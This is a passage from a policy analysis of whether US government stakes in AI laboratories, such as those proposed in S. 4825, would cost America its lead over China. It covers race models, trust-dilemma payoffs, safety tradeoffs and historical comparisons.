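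Starting with the pilot, rather than merging immediately, would let the government compare it with the private laboratories before closing any of them. For the first few years, though, the pilot would compete with those laboratories for chips and staff, and having more partners would slow decisions. Belfield admits that the F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and ranks the allied partnership as the least feasible option, behind private development and a purely national project.

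Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one project and the government behind it, leaving no rival with the expertise to expose abuses. Forethought also doubts that a merger would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first, partly because China would probably respond by speeding up. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see one clear benefit in a US national project, a low risk that outsiders would misuse the technology, but they rate the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. They also list keeping a lead over other countries among the challenges the project would have to overcome.

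## The argument from competition with foreign adversaries

Critics of government ownership say that it would let China win the AI race. Their argument has four premises:

1. Government ownership would slow the American laboratories.
2. China would not slow down by as much.
3. The lost lead would matter for American security.
4. No other benefit of ownership would outweigh that loss.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. The evidence that government ownership slows a company is fairly good for stakes that give the state control, but there is very little for a passive 5% stake. Critics have said much less about how China would respond, how valuable the lead is, and what the public might gain.

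### Who makes the argument

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that S. 4825 would "hand China the lead". One of its reasons is that the bill would tax companies' gross receipts and so take money they would have reinvested, but this misreads the bill, under which companies would pay the tax in new shares.

*The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, published by the technology trade association NetChoice, opposes federal stakes of any size. It argues that private companies can change their plans much faster than the federal government can, so copying China's "state-controlled" model would mean giving up the race. But China's leading AI laboratories are mostly private, and a 5% federal stake would give American laboratories only about as much state ownership as DeepSeek has.

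The same fear of China leads other people to want more state control. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that Congress's US-China commission made a Manhattan Project-like program its top recommendation in 2024. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. These people may agree with R Street about the danger from China, but they disagree about whether the state would slow the laboratories down.

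Some people use the race argument and also support a government stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). By July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares. Either OpenAI doesn't think a small stake would make the United States lose the race, or it values political goodwill more than winning.

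### How Beijing might respond

The Chinese government could respond to a US government stake in AI companies by speeding up its own laboratories, tightening its control over them, or doing nothing. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to keep steering the laboratories without taking them over. Beijing can already influence a laboratory through licensing, data rules, government contracts and access to computing power. A takeover might drive away the best researchers and make the rest answer to bureaucrats.

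In its view, five things might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- An indispensable laboratory resists the state's guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with different interests.
- Chinese laboratories move their computing beyond the state's reach.

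The list does not include an American government shareholding. Even in these cases, the Chinese government would probably start with tighter licenses and compulsory access to models.

But Beijing might misread the purpose of an American government stake in an AI company. In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to protect itself, a rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the posting of its engineers to the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often treat Beijing's steering of Chinese companies as effectively nationalization. Federal directors on the boards of American laboratories would fit what Chinese analysts already believe. A fund that only collected dividends for citizens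 would be harder to mistake for a weapons program.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) diagrams how such a contest could grow. In the model, a country responds to a rival's AI power by adding chips, electricity and skilled workers, which gives the rival a reason to disrupt those supplies. The model has no numbers, so it cannot show how strong the response would be.

China's response could matter as much as the original American slowdown. If China keeps its pace, a 10% American slowdown shortens the American lead by 1.2 months a year. If Beijing became alarmed and sped up its laboratories by 5%, the lead would shrink by 1.8 months a year. If it tightened control over them and slowed them by 5%, the lead would shrink by 0.6 months a year. For now, a chip shortage makes it hard for Beijing to speed up its laboratories, but a few bad rules could slow them down.

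It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They worry that China may join the race if Americans keep insisting there is one. But Abiri quotes Xi Jinping's call in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Both can be right, because a country can compete hard in AI without aiming for superintelligence. Neither side has much evidence about what Chinese leaders say in private.

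China could also gain customers without any change in the pace of research. The Cairo Review predicts that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models will make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't switch them off. A government veto over an American laboratory's decisions would probably add to foreign customers' worry that Washington could cut off their access to American models.

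### What a lead of months is worth

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the belief among supporters of a race that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that this would happen only if AI improved very suddenly and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, rivals would build their own systems and stay roughly level.

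A few months could therefore decide the contest only if progress were extremely fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models what such progress might look like. At full speed in this model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A country three months behind would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

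But the same scenario carries a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tests 25%. Katzke and Futerman argue that the scenario itself creates the danger. Very fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control the AI, and a rival that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack the leader's data centers first. Even a victory without war or disaster would give enormous power to the few people in charge of the system, which could end the democracy that the victory was meant to protect.

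They conclude that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

(Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their text makes clear that they mean the reverse.)

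Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these payoffs, holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, so the United States would need only a little trust in China.

The result depends on the payoff from winning alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better for the United States whatever China did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control could reasonably choose 12. So could a leader who expects to be one of the people in charge of it, because that leader would benefit from the concentration of power that threatens citizens.

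Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear might still lead a country to race. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than human extinction, it will build superintelligence. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%. The US government would also need the power to hold back its own laboratories, or China would have little reason to trust its promise. Board seats could provide some of that power, but so could an ordinary law.

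Even without superintelligence, a lead of a few months has some military value. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A lead also gives defenders time to repair security flaws before a rival's models can find them, though this advantage is temporary.

Over a decade or more, the spread of AI through the economy probably matters more than which country leads in developing it. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by using it widely, even if another country leads in inventing it. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States had spread machine tools through more of its industry and became the larger industrial power. If AI follows that pattern, a few months' delay at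 OpenAI would do the United States little harm. A law that made data centers more expensive would do more harm, because hospitals and factories need data centers to run the models they already have.

### Why a close race cuts safety

A lead might also matter because it gives the leader time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

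A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity: when it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also roughly *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is no better than staying behind if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

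With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%, and then halving enmity brings it back to 60%.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity and μ both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, those figures are 50% and 80%.

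This supports the critics up to a point, because if ownership shrank the American lead, a close race with China could make both countries less careful. But in the model, the leader's safety depends on its nearest rival, which for an American laboratory is another American laboratory. Losing a month to China would therefore change nothing until a Chinese laboratory moved into second place. This would not hold if countries were far more hostile to each other than companies are, but the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams.

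Government ownership might reduce enmity between American laboratories, since a government fund that owned half of every laboratory would gain whichever one won the race. Armstrong and colleagues favor going further by encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer teams competing.

The model leaves out a great deal. The race happens once, and only the winner's precautions matter, so a laboratory in third place can't cause an accident. The model has no regulator and no customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. In a newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can watch and respond to each other's progress, although they see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay.

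People may also behave differently from the teams in the model. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind tended to take more risks. If laboratories do the same, an American laboratory might become less careful after China overtook it. But the experimental race was short, players risked only their own payoffs, and the main findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

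### How the race claim works against rules

If fear of China were enough to reject a government stake, it would also be enough to reject almost any safety rule that slowed an AI lab. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and traces its use in American politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI and Google cited international competition when they asked the federal government to limit state rules.

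Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. A draft of China's 2023 rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a license before launching a product. The final version dropped that requirement but kept strict controls on content. When one government loosens its rules for fear of the other, it gives the other a reason to loosen its own further.

Abiri writes that the argument works only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and a faster country is a safer one, and rejects all three assumptions. The evidence on whether the lead lasts is mixed. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but such percentages are a poor guide to how many months ahead the United States is. Measured in months, the American lead has lasted since 2023. It has also stayed short, so the United States would have to keep giving up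 safeguards to maintain it.

Abiri's defense of regulation is less useful to supporters of government ownership. Clear rules can encourage investment because companies know what to expect, and environmental rules have sometimes led to new products. But a government shareholder has discretion, so its demands are harder to predict than those of a published rule.

Abiri also points out that the race claim serves companies that want to avoid oversight. That is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

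### Slowing down on purpose

Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", so for him a slowdown can be a benefit of ownership. R Street sees the same aim in an earlier bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. It would have imposed a moratorium on data centers until Congress passed laws to ensure that AI is safe and effective, a standard R Street thinks no system could ever meet.

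*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the safety case for slowing with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developers know how to handle. Safety research raises that level. Racing leaves less time for this research at each stage and makes it harder to stop when researchers find a problem.

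Gan estimates that, in the 75% scenario, a common rule binding three racing laboratories would stretch the 18-month takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%. These figures depend on invented inputs, and the calculation leaves out what customers and patients would lose by waiting. A single laboratory that held back would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

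S. 4825 forbids its commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, so the commission could not impose a common pace on American laboratories, even with half the votes in each. It would also have no power over Chinese laboratories. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. If they did, Congress could enforce it without the government owning any shares.

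In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making its models behave as intended). Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so the delay showed that a company with profit-seeking investors can slow down without a government owner. But the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and its competitors hadn't stopped.

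A lasting 10% slowdown of the whole American industry would set back progress by about 36 days a year, at least 12 times as much. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few weeks of confusion at one laboratory after a change of ownership would hardly affect the race, and that pausing one training run would do little to make AI safer.

The reason for a slowdown also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a "healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety when the danger is greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs a government that cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. Ownership could use up the lead without improving safety. If capital becomes more expensive, a laboratory might cut its safety team along with everything else.

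The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model offer one way to weigh safety against the lead. Suppose a slowdown shifts *x* percentage points of probability from disaster to American success, and *y* points from American success to Chinese success. The slowdown is worthwhile if *x* is greater than *e* × *y*, where *e* is how bad a Chinese victory would be relative to a disaster. For someone who considers a Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster, cutting the risk of disaster by one point would justify raising China's chance of winning by anything less than two points. Critics who say that nothing could outweigh the lost lead assume either that ownership would do almost nothing for safety or that a Chinese victory would be close to the worst possible outcome.

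Government ownership could have benefits besides safety. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. These are harder to compare with months of lead over foreign rivals, but a public that shares in AI's profits might be less inclined to support a moratorium on data centers.

### Whether the state would slow its own investment

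R Street itself argues that a government that owned half of the AI industry might push it to go faster. Once voters expect a yearly payment from the fund, a president will want the companies to deliver it, especially before an election. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that the government would have reasons to keep the companies from ever failing. NetChoice expects the government to protect today's leading laboratories from new competitors.

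These predictions seem to conflict with the claim that government ownership would give China the lead. Critics can reconcile the two if the government wants quick profits instead of research. A laboratory could then raise its prices, release models with less testing and delay its most ambitious work. It would fall behind and become less safe, which neither Sanders nor his critics want.

The Dutch gas industry shows how slowly a state can act when doing so would reduce its income. The state owned 40% of the partnership behind the Groningen gas field and received most of the profits. After a strong earthquake in 2012, the mining regulator advised cutting production as quickly as possible, but production rose the next year. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and its partners, Shell and ExxonMobil, had long ignored residents' interests. Regular production ended that October,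 more than ten years after the regulator's advice.

S. 4825 gives its commission a duty to public safety and some independence, but the president would appoint its members, and the fund's value would depend on the companies' success. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who oppose AI rules for fear of falling behind. A commission appointed by Trump would be more likely to speed up the laboratories than to slow them down, and a later president could appoint one that did the opposite.
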